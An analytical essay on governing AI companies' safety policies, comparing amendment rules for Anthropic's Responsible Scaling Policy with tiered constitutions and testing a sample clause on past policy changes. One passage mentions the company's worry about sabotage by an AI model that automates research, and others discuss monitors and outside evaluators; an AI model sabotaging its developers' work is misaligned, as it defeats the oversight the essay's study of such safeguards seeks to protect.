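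### How quickly Anthropic's rules dated

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped several of the detailed rules for testing models that were in the first version of its RSP. It stopped fixing its tests in advance, because tests chosen early might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a rule to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's full abilities, and another that required a sixfold margin before a threshold. Anthropic said that new research could make such methods obsolete, and that the science of testing was too immature for it to know how large the margin should be.

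Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous rather than obsolete. When Anthropic revised the definition for the second time, in July 2026, it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic decided that it would not.

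Even the clearer definition requires more precision than the evidence allows. The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's illustration, ordinary progress multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 81. Zinner reports that METR used the unredacted August risk report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, which would multiply the measure by about 76. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

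Security against theft by states posed a different problem. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would require it within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to reach it in time without something like a pause, possibly lasting years.

New knowledge explains the changes to the tests better than it explains the retreat on security. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". If the security target was unrealistic from the start, checking it more carefully in 2023 would have helped more than making the policy easier to amend in 2026.

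Anthropic's record suggests that p is high for detailed testing rules. But a list of amendments doesn't measure p directly, because some amendments may be self-serving, and those belong on the other side of the inequality.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky wants each commitment to remove as much risk as possible for the burden it places on the business. His concern is safety, because he thinks rules that are very burdensome and achieve little will provoke a backlash.

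His evidence comes from working under the old policy, which he credits with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse for weapons. That work required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. The target was demanding but achievable, so people worked towards it. The next level's targets were meant to create urgency but were so remote that they removed it, because staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not arrive soon.

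Karnofsky also thinks the policy distorted risk assessment because he felt pressure to find that models had not reached the next thresholds. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one, it would have had to pause or slow down, which could have severely damaged the company and, in his view, brought the public little benefit.

A rigid rule can also lead people to work towards its wording rather than its purpose. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. He expects the problem to be worse when the people carrying out a rule think it unreasonable, because they will try to satisfy only its letter.

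He thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, but he cannot specify them in advance because they depend on the political climate and on what evidence would persuade others. At the wrong moment, a pause could make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire staff.

Karnofsky would still like it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. In terms of the inequality, he wants a high b and a low g.

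The inequality omits the harm from distorted assessment that he describes, which occurs even if nobody proposes an amendment. Entrenching the durable rule in the first table had a net benefit of 10.5. If the rule's severe consequences made staff 15 percentage points more likely to overlook a danger that would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm would rise by 15, which is more than the benefit.

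But the distortion arises because the people who assess a model also face the consequences of an unwelcome result. A company could keep those consequences and have outsiders do the assessment. This would only reduce the problem, because the company would still have reasons to argue with the outsiders or withhold data from them.

Events since the rewrite give Karnofsky some support. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold, relying on models it expected as evidence. A company facing a compulsory pause might well have waited for firmer evidence. The announcement was easier to make, however, because the policy no longer required security against theft by states at that point.

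### The critics' replies

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may have been right to change its policy, but thinks the company should still face consequences for breaking a promise. He knows of almost nobody who wants Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would.

His complaint rests on what Anthropic's employees told people. In 2023 a critic objected that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read it. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind Anthropic even if it later changed its mind. Mowshowitz argues that the company gained from this impression because it made working there more acceptable to people who worried about AI.

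Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the text was clear, not that it would never change. Those are different claims, but someone who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know what the company will do.

Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy and should still be accountable for having made it. This is reasonable, because a company that faces no consequences for breaking promises has little reason to avoid making careless ones. Those consequences also work as a mild form of entrenchment. They discourage the company from loosening a policy for a small gain, but leave it free to drop a rule that has become seriously harmful.

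Another criticism is that Anthropic should have stated its conditions openly from the start. The 2024 exit clause applied only if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach one first. He fears Anthropic will use the argument that other companies are worse to justify going ahead almost regardless of the danger. He also regrets the loss of commitments that were damaging to break, because he thinks they pushed the company to prepare.

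Williams and Freund's criticism is narrower and harder to answer. They largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, but think the company could have made more commitments that did not depend on its rivals. It could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Karnofsky's objections apply mainly to rules based on predictions about which dangers and safeguards will matter. A staffing rule depends much less on such predictions, so it can be firm at little risk.

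In a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei also defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he pointed to costly decisions the company had made anyway, such as its strict biology safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model.

The halt to general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November is another such decision. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The halt is only a few days old, so it cannot yet settle whether he was wrong. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would show this or who would judge it.

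### Procedures instead of numbers

The case for a short unamendable core also applies to rules that are hard, but not impossible, to amend. A requirement that an outside reviewer check each new model is unlikely to need correction, so even a strict amendment process blocks few useful changes to it.

A company can follow procedures without achieving anything. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the new RSP forces a company to write good risk reports. He relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports and put pressure on the companies with the worst ones. A stronger procedure would also guarantee the reviewer's budget, time and access to data, and specify what happens if the reviewer disagrees with the company.

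### Goals instead of methods

In 2024 Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 controls with a description of the results the controls should achieve. Engineers could then adopt a better classifier or a new security tool without asking the board to amend the policy. By July 2026 the company considered fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

People can disagree about what a goal means. Some Anthropic staff thought ASL-3 security required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to model weights, while others thought it did not. Karnofsky considered the first reading too ambitious for the time available and the second fairly easy to satisfy. The May 2025 amendment adopted the second reading.

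A goal can also be unreachable, as security against theft by states was. Before a company entrenches a goal, it should ask the people who would have to meet it whether they can. It should also state what it will do if they fail. For example, it could promise to build every feasible protection, publish how far it still falls short of the goal, and let an outside body decide whether it may release the model.

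### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Thresholds and technical requirements will still need numbers, and an expiry date may work better for these than a demanding amendment rule. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap already uses target dates. In February 2026 the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to match its bug-bounty participants at finding ways past its weapons classifiers, and said it was moderately confident of succeeding. It met the goal in October and has kept the goal's original wording in a public archive, so outsiders can compare the promise with the result. But the company had attached no penalty to missing the date.

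How often to review a rule depends on how fast it goes out of date and how much harm each review is likely to cause. Suppose an outdated rule does 50 units of harm for each year it stays in force. A threshold has about a 26% chance of going out of date in any year, and a general principle about a 3% chance. Each review has a 5% chance of producing a self-serving proposal that would do 100 units of harm, and the amendment rule blocks 60% of those, so a review does 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 units of harm on average. The table adds the yearly harm from outdated rules to the yearly harm from reviews.

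| Time between reviews | Yearly cost for the threshold | Yearly cost for the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| 6 months | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 year | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 13.4 | 2.5 |

Of these intervals, six months is best for the threshold and two years for the principle. These figures depend on invented numbers, but reviewing the whole policy on a single schedule is probably a mistake. It would either expose the principles to unnecessary attempts to loosen them or leave faulty thresholds in place too long.

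A fixed review date stops a company from reopening a rule just when a model is about to cross it. But an important discovery may come a week after a review, so some events should trigger an early review. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. That is a sensible trigger, although the company decides when to move up. An outside reviewer who finds that a threshold no longer measures the danger should also be able to start a review.

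If the date passes without a decision, the rule should stay in force, for the same reason that a safeguard should outlast an expiring lock. But if it stays in force indefinitely, directors who like it can delay the decision, and the company may keep using a faulty test. A better default would keep the rule in force and bar the release of any new frontier model until the board renews or replaces the rule. Supporters and opponents of the rule would then both want a decision. Since the bar would pressure the board to accept a weaker rule quickly, any replacement that loosens the policy should still need the trustees' consent.

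## Where the comparison between states and firms breaks down

When a rule bars an AI company from releasing new models until its board acts, the board comes under pressure because rivals keep releasing theirs. Parliaments rarely face that kind of pressure. Sweden must hold two parliamentary votes, with an election between them, to amend its constitution, but the delay doesn't lead its citizens to move to another country. AI developers cite competition more than any other difference between states and firms, and it weakens some constitutional devices far more than others.

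### The argument from competition

The introduction to Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) rests on a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. The total risk from AI depends on all the leading developers. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others go ahead without any, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

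Anthropic ties three commitments to its rivals' conduct. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause that works in the opposite direction.

| Clause | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | It delays development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
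| Rivals are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | It matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction, and delays if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could adopt at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match the safeguard, but need not delay |
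| OpenAI's clause | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |

### When a promise helps, harms or changes nothing

Suppose a careful company and its rival each choose strict or loose safeguards. Strict safeguards lower a company's payoff by 1. Each company with loose safeguards creates a danger that lowers both companies' payoffs by 3. If only one company is strict, it falls behind and loses another 4, while the other gains a lead. A lead would be worth 4 to the careful company. It would be worth either 4 to the rival or, if customers and regulators would shun the only careless developer, 1.

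| Careful company | Rival | Careful company's payoff | Rival's payoff if a lead is worth 4 | Rival's payoff if a lead is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Strict | Loose | −8 | 1 | −2 |
| Loose | Strict | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| Loose | Loose | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Without a promise, the careful company does better with loose safeguards whatever its rival does. The rival then chooses loose safeguards too, and both end up with a payoff of −6.

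Suppose the careful company makes a binding promise to be strict. If a lead is worth 4 to the rival, the rival stays loose and the promise hurts the careful company, whose payoff falls to −8. If a lead is worth only 1, the rival also prefers to be strict, and both companies' payoffs rise to −1. If the careful company rated the danger from each loose company at 6, it would be strict anyway, and the promise would change nothing.

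The competition argument therefore holds only when a rival gains a lot by being the sole careless developer. Even then, the promise may help the public, because it leaves one careless company instead of two. If the two would have been equally dangerous, the total danger rises only if the rival becomes more than twice as dangerous as it takes over the other's business. Anthropic would reply that the world also loses a careful company's research and influence. That forecast is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

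Williams and Freund think a pause could also have changed the rivals' situation. It would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. In the table, that would move the rival from the fourth column to the fifth.

A conditional promise can work even where an unconditional one fails. Suppose the careful company promises to be strict if and only if its rival is. A rival that values a lead at 4 then gets −1 with strict safeguards and −6 without them, so it chooses strict safeguards. Anthropic's second commitment follows this logic.

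Such a promise depends on recognising a rival's conduct. Let e be the chance that the careful company mistakes a strict rival for a loose one, and f the chance of the opposite mistake. The rival expects −1 − 7e from being strict and −6 + 7f from being loose, so it chooses to be strict if e + f is below 5/7, or about 0.71. This leaves a lot of room for error. But Anthropic only has to match a rival if it has "strong evidence", and it admits that it will often lack the information. If it recognised a strict rival only a quarter of the time, e would be 0.75 and the rival would do better to stay loose.

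OpenAI's clause, unlike Anthropic's, puts the burden of proof on lowering safeguards, since OpenAI must first confirm that a rival is careless. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place while Anthropic's stronger ones never take effect, so OpenAI's clause is the safer default for outsiders. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not remain.

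Anthropic's second commitment also depends on every relevant competitor being careful. If each of four rivals has an 80% chance of being careful, independently of the others, the chance that all four are is only 41%. As long as one rival is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, even if the other three are careful.

### Whether the clauses bind Anthropic now

Neither clause probably requires Anthropic to delay today. The first commitment covers models that the company will imminently develop, and Anthropic declared in November that it had met its automated-research threshold. But Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had started to speed up its own development across the industry, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same point. Showing that all its competitors are careful would be just as hard. However, Zinner reports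 that the company is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

The halt to general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November was therefore voluntary. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that it described the decision as a competitive disadvantage. Both companies held back without waiting for a rival's promise. This counts against the strongest form of the competition argument but doesn't refute weaker forms, since a short pause sets a company back much less than an open-ended one. OpenAI argues for shared rules because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals.

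Some safeguards slow a company far less than a pause would. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced more monitoring of its models' reasoning, and Constantin puts the computing overhead at about 20%. If that overhead applied to all its work, OpenAI would get ten months' work out of a year's computing. A company with that handicap could still compete.

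Competition most weakens promises to stop at a threshold and one-way rules that cover expensive future safeguards. It has little effect on rules about who must approve lowering a safeguard or what the company must publish first, because these cause delay only when somebody wants to lower one. The political economist Andrew Hall argues similarly in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). He doubts that well-designed limits on a company's power would slow it down, and thinks the first company to accept outside oversight would make refusal embarrassing for the others. Failing that, he suggests that Anthropic offer to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work once OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same, as in arms control.

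A rule for the whole industry would remove the problem. Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second is legally difficult because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks.

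Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A limit on every company would tend to preserve the leader's position, so Anthropic's support for one is weaker evidence of sacrifice than a limit it places only on itself.

### Customers, capital and staff can leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation in decline, leaving (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which had little reason to improve once their most demanding customers had switched to lorries.

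Emigrating is hard, so most citizens who dislike a constitutional change stay and oppose it. An AI researcher can change companies much more easily. This weakens safeguards that rely on insiders, such as a staff ballot or a shared habit of treating any loosening of the safety policy as serious. Suppose 55 of a company's 100 researchers oppose a loosening, enough to defeat it in a ballot. If 15 of them resign in protest before the vote, only 40 of the remaining 85 oppose it, and it passes.

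The company could reduce this problem by letting a minority of staff, perhaps a third, start an outside review. Hall similarly proposes an employee petition that could trigger a 90-day delay.

Exit can also support a safety policy. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He finds that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to develop AI faster as well as more safely.

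Hall's historical example shows when the threat of exit can hold a ruler to a promise. Before 1688 the English Crown often broke the terms of its loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. After that, the Crown needed Parliament's consent for major changes to taxes or loan terms. Following the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, Hall calls this limit self-enforcing because both sides had reasons to respect it.

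The Crown's lenders wanted it to keep its promises. Safety-minded researchers want an AI company to keep its promises too, but many of its investors would gain if it dropped a costly safeguard. Selling shares to another investor takes no cash out of the company. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that the company had $131 billion on hand. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it will need new money from people who can refuse to provide it.

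### No voters, and authors still in charge

The public has never ratified a company's safety policy. Double passage, which requires two votes with a general election between them, is therefore weaker in a company, which has no such election. The theory behind eternity clauses also applies less well, because it holds that a founding people stands above the legislature. A board that loosens a safety policy mainly faces critics who have no vote, whereas a government that attacks a constitution may face voters and opposition parties.

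Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, calls this lack of a democratic body the "political community deficit". He is writing about the document that Anthropic uses to train Claude, but the point applies equally to the RSP. He also describes a partial remedy that Anthropic tried in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

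A company could convene a similar panel between two votes on loosening its safety policy. It could judge how much risk people should accept for a given benefit, but would be less able to judge whether a test of a model is sound. A panel of Americans would also leave out most of the people a catastrophe could harm.

The people who wrote the RSP, or their close colleagues, still run the company and interpret the text. This is partly because the policy is new, since several framers of the US Constitution also went on to govern under it. But it weakens vague limits, because those in charge can always explain what they meant. Precise wording and an arbitrator for disputed clauses would both help.

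Hall asks what happens once such people leave. He compares Anthropic to Prussia under Frederick the Great, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure that bound his successors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the company as a whole, since Anthropic has a trust whose members choose their own successors. The comparison fits the RSP better, because a later board could rewrite that policy.

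### Reviewers without a court's powers

No independent court hears most disputes about a safety policy. This weakens one-way rules most, because somebody has to decide whether a change loosens the policy. Outside reviewers can give an opinion, but competition limits what they can publish. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A judge could examine such evidence in private and then issue a binding order, but METR has no power to issue one.

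Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's and check whether the company keeps its commitments. These evaluators could also improve promises that are conditional on what rivals do, by giving companies reliable information about each other. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But unlike a bank supervisor, an evaluator invited by a company doesn't work for an authority that can give the company orders, and can only report.

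### A government above the company

A sovereign state has no superior that can simply set its constitution aside, but a company is subject to a government, whose decisions its trustees cannot veto even if they can veto the board's. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July.

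A government can also press for weaker limits. Abiri recounts that in February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then named the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, and Anthropic sued. The military kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran in March because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly.

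The limits Anthropic defended were in its contract, and Claude's constitution played no part. This suggests that a company should write its most important limits into agreements it can ask a court to enforce. It could also promise to disclose, where the law allows, any order to weaken a safeguard. Neither step would stop a determined government, and Abiri concludes that only public institutions can settle such questions.

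### Where a company has it easier

The state can override a company, but it can also make the company's promises enforceable. Courts can hold a company to its charter, and a legislature can forbid it to drop a safeguard. If the law also bound the company's rivals, keeping the safeguard would not put the company at a disadvantage against them.

A company can also sign a contract that lets outsiders suspend its decisions, whereas a country would rarely give foreigners that power over its government. Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review. He designed it to prevent dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI system, but it could also protect a safety policy. Its members would need the expertise to judge advanced models, and Hall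 admits that no outside body has it yet.

A company's entrenched rules can also be shorter than a national constitution, which has to organise courts, taxes and armies, so they should need fewer amendments. Anthropic's whole policy is 21 pages long, including its changelog, and the part worth entrenching might fit on one page.

### Whether constitutional language misleads

Some critics think companies should avoid the word "constitution". In *The Code Is Not the Law* (2026), Klaassen and Schroeder object that Anthropic borrows the legitimacy of public law for Claude's constitution without accepting public accountability. In a state, different people write, enforce and interpret the law, but Anthropic does all three. The company's spokesperson acknowledged that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on this constitution. Klaassen and Schroeder see the February 2026 rewrite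 of the RSP as another sign that safety becomes negotiable when competition intensifies.

Hall agrees that Claude's constitution is not a real constitution, and calls documents that companies can rewrite at will "memos". But he draws the opposite lesson, that Anthropic should write a constitution for itself, with outside enforcement and an amendment process that it does not control alone.

Both positions allow for borrowing techniques from constitutions. A second vote or an outside veto can make a safety policy harder to loosen without making it democratic. Klaassen and Schroeder warn that readers may assume protections that do not exist. That can happen even when a company does not use the word "constitution", as it did with the RSP's commitment to pause.

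## A tiered amendment rule tested on three real changes

A company can make some parts of its safety policy harder to change than others, just as many constitutions use a tiered amendment rule to protect some provisions more strongly. In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau present tiered design as a third model, alongside short, rigid constitutions like that of the United States and long, flexible ones like those of many American states.

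### Canada and South Africa

Canada has five amendment procedures, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies (2019), and the subject of an amendment determines which one applies. The table follows the official text in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*.

| Subject | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Most matters, including the Senate's powers and new provinces | Parliament and seven of the ten provinces, with at least half of the provinces' population |
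| The monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court and the amendment procedures themselves | Parliament and every province |
| Matters that concern only some provinces, such as a shared boundary | Parliament and the provinces concerned |
| Other matters of federal government and Parliament | Parliament alone |
| A province's own constitution | That province's legislature alone |

Under the first procedure, an amendment normally cannot take effect until a year after the resolution that started the process. It lapses if it is not in force within three years.

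South Africa sorts provisions mainly by importance. Section 1 of its constitution lists the country's founding values, such as human dignity, non-racialism and the rule of law. Changing it takes 75% of the National Assembly, or 300 votes out of 400, and six of the nine provinces. Changing the Bill of Rights takes two-thirds of the Assembly, or 267 votes, and six provinces. For everything else, two-thirds of the Assembly is enough, unless the amendment affects the provinces.

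Both countries protect the highest tier from a two-step repeal. Canada requires unanimity to change its amendment procedures, and South Africa's 75% rule also applies to changes to the rule itself. The South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) requires 30 days' public notice before anyone introduces an amendment and another 30 days before the Assembly votes. An amending bill may not contain unrelated provisions.

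Deciding what belongs in the top tier is harder than setting the thresholds. ConstitutionNet's *Variation of amendment procedures within one constitution* suggests that this probably can't be decided in the abstract, because the answer depends on a country's past experience. A company can at least check which of its own rules it has rewritten, and when.

### A sample clause

The clause below has three tiers. Technical annexes contain test methods and lists of security controls. Standards contain the capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them. The core contains the duty to publish a risk assessment before a release, the right of outsiders to review it, and the commitment to pause. The commitment to pause is too disputed for an unamendable clause, but it can go in this core because the core can change after a year.

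> 1. The Responsible Scaling Officer may change a technical annex by publishing the new text and the reasons for it.
> 2. The board may loosen a standard if five directors and three trustees approve. The company must publish the proposed text and its reasons at least 60 days before they vote.
> 3. The board may loosen the core if five directors and three trustees approve the same text twice, between 12 and 18 months apart. Before the second vote, an outside reviewer approved by the trustees must publish its findings.
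> 4. Four directors may tighten any part of this policy with immediate effect.
> 5. In an emergency, four directors and two trustees may loosen a standard or the core at once. The loosening lapses after 90 days unless they have confirmed it under paragraph 2 or 3. They may not renew it for the same reason.
> 6. This clause is part of the core.

The 60 days match South Africa's two notice periods combined. They also leave a company that has used the emergency route 30 days to publish a permanent proposal. An emergency change to the core will almost always lapse, because confirming it takes at least a year. The clause would need backing from the company's charter or a contract, because a board that controlled the whole policy could delete it.

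### The assumptions

To test this clause on past changes, suppose that it was already in force at Anthropic before May 2025 and that all seven board seats were filled. Suppose also that Anthropic published each proposal on the day the real change took effect, and that the first vote on any change to the core took place that same day. Finally, suppose that at least five directors would have supported each change. The board did approve all three, but perhaps by a smaller majority.

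The trustees' votes are harder to guess because Anthropic only had to consult them. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) names four trustees and reports one vacancy. If the trust had four trustees and one vacancy throughout, any two trustees could have blocked a loosening.

Trustee vacancies make the clause much harder to satisfy. Suppose each director and trustee independently has a 0.8 probability of approving a sound proposal to loosen the policy. The chance that at least five directors and three trustees approve it is 80% with five trustees in office, 70% with four and 44% with three. The trust had only three members from August until Stubbs's appointment in October 2026.

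One of those vacancies arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that this affected his work as a trustee. Still, a company that gives trustees a veto should bar them from working for it for a few years after they leave, so that the hope of a job cannot sway their votes.

| Change | Part of the clause | Who could have blocked it | Earliest date in force |
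|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer insiders covered, 14 May 2025 | Standards | Three directors or two trustees | 13 July 2025 |
| Rewrite, 24 February 2026 | Core | Three directors or two trustees, at either vote | 24 February 2027 |
| Outside reviews at the trust's request, 29 April 2026 | Tightening | Four directors | 29 April 2026 |

### May 2025: which insiders to guard against

The ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it had to stop. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

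Anthropic argued in its changelog that these dangers did not call for protection against such insiders. It said that amateurs seeking a weapon were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could steal them. For models that could automate research, the company worried about sabotage by the AI itself. The argument about weapons is reasonable, but the one about research is weaker, because a model that can do a researcher's work is worth stealing, and the thief might use it to build more dangerous models.

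How much the change matters also depends on how many people count as sophisticated insiders. The category includes employees with access to systems that process model weights, who could make up a large share of the technical staff. A criminal group that took over one of their accounts would have the same access.

Under the sample clause, the old wording would still have applied when Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May. Anthropic could have complied with it, used interim measures that gave the same assurance, or delayed the release by up to 52 days. It could also have avoided the delay by publishing its proposal by 23 March. Anthropic had already thought its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, might need ASL-3, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then prepared for later models. It therefore had time to give notice, if it had spotted the problem with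 insiders by 23 March.

If the argument had convinced the trustees, the clause would have delayed Anthropic by a few weeks at most. It would also have given outsiders a chance to ask how many employees the change affected and whether the company's security met the old wording. But two sceptical trustees could have kept the old wording in force, and Anthropic might then have spent months protecting against a fairly unlikely kind of theft.

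### February 2026: the rewrite

The rewrite removed the commitment to pause, so it would have needed two votes and an outside review. The old text would still be in force in December 2026. If the commitment had been a standard instead, the board could have dropped it on 25 April 2026, after 60 days' notice. The clause's effect on this change therefore depends almost entirely on the commitment's tier.

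The extra year might not have led to a pause, because the old text still had its exit clause tied to rivals' behaviour. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, it might have had to choose between pausing and publicly using that exit. An emergency loosening adopted on 10 November would have lapsed on 8 February 2027, 16 days before the earliest possible second vote.

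A pause could have been long and expensive. Even without one, the staff would have spent another year under requirements that Karnofsky believed were distorting their risk assessments.

Anthropic could have reduced the delay by starting earlier. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and a first vote then would have allowed a second a year later. But both votes must be on the same text, which Anthropic would have had to write before it had any experience running the ASL-3 protections.

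Under the tiered rule, four directors could have adopted the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026 as tightenings, and only the loosenings would have had to wait. But management may have been willing to accept the new duties only if the old ones were removed at the same time, in which case splitting the package could have delayed the new duties too.

### April 2026: reviews at the trust's request

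Version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, gave it the power to approve the reviewers and required the company to brief it regularly. All three changes give an independent body more information or control, so under the tiered rule four directors could have adopted them on the same day. If the rule had treated tightening and loosening alike, a change to outside review would have belonged to the core, and the trustees would have had to wait until 29 April 2027 for it.

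The clause would also have made this change easier to start, because paragraph 4 lets any four directors act without waiting for a proposal from management.

A director who opposed the change could have argued that it was partly a loosening, because the trust could prevent reviews by rejecting every proposed reviewer. The trust seems unlikely to do this, because the trustees want the information.

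### Who decides which tier applies

The clause does not specify who classifies a change, and the classification can matter more than the votes. The May 2025 change was in a footnote, so an officer who treated footnotes as technical detail could have made it in a day under paragraph 1.

Anthropic has tended to describe its changes as small. It called the May 2025 change "a minor revision" in its log of updates. It called version 2.1 "minor updates", although that version dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It described version 3.1 as a clarification, although it acknowledged in the changelog "some substantive changes" to the automated-research threshold. Each description is defensible, but together they show why the company should not have the final say on how significant a change is.

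Canada had the same kind of dispute when its federal government argued that Parliament alone could limit senators' terms. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that term limits needed the consent of seven provinces, and that abolishing the Senate needed the consent of all ten.

Trustees could veto any change by calling it a loosening, so an outside arbitrator should classify disputed changes. Under South Africa's constitution, a third of the National Assembly's members can challenge an Act in the Constitutional Court within 30 days of its signature, and the court can suspend the Act until it decides. Similarly, three directors or two trustees could refer a change to the arbitrator, who could suspend it in the meantime. This would work only if the directors or trustees noticed the change, which is difficult if the officer edits the annexes every week.

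A company can also weaken a rule without changing its wording, by moving it to a lower tier or to a separate document such as Anthropic's roadmap. The arbitrator should treat such a move as a loosening of a rule in its original tier.

The word "emergency" is also open to dispute. In May 2025, Anthropic might have argued that delaying a finished model was an emergency. Two of the four trustees would have had to agree, but the clause contains no test for them to apply.

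Finally, paragraph 4 lets a narrow majority bind its successors. Four directors can add a rule to the core in an afternoon, but removing it takes five directors, three trustees and at least a year. This may make directors hesitate to tighten the core. The company could treat each addition as a standard for its first year, then move it into the core only if five directors and three trustees agree. But new protections would then be easier to remove during their first year, when the company is just discovering their drawbacks.
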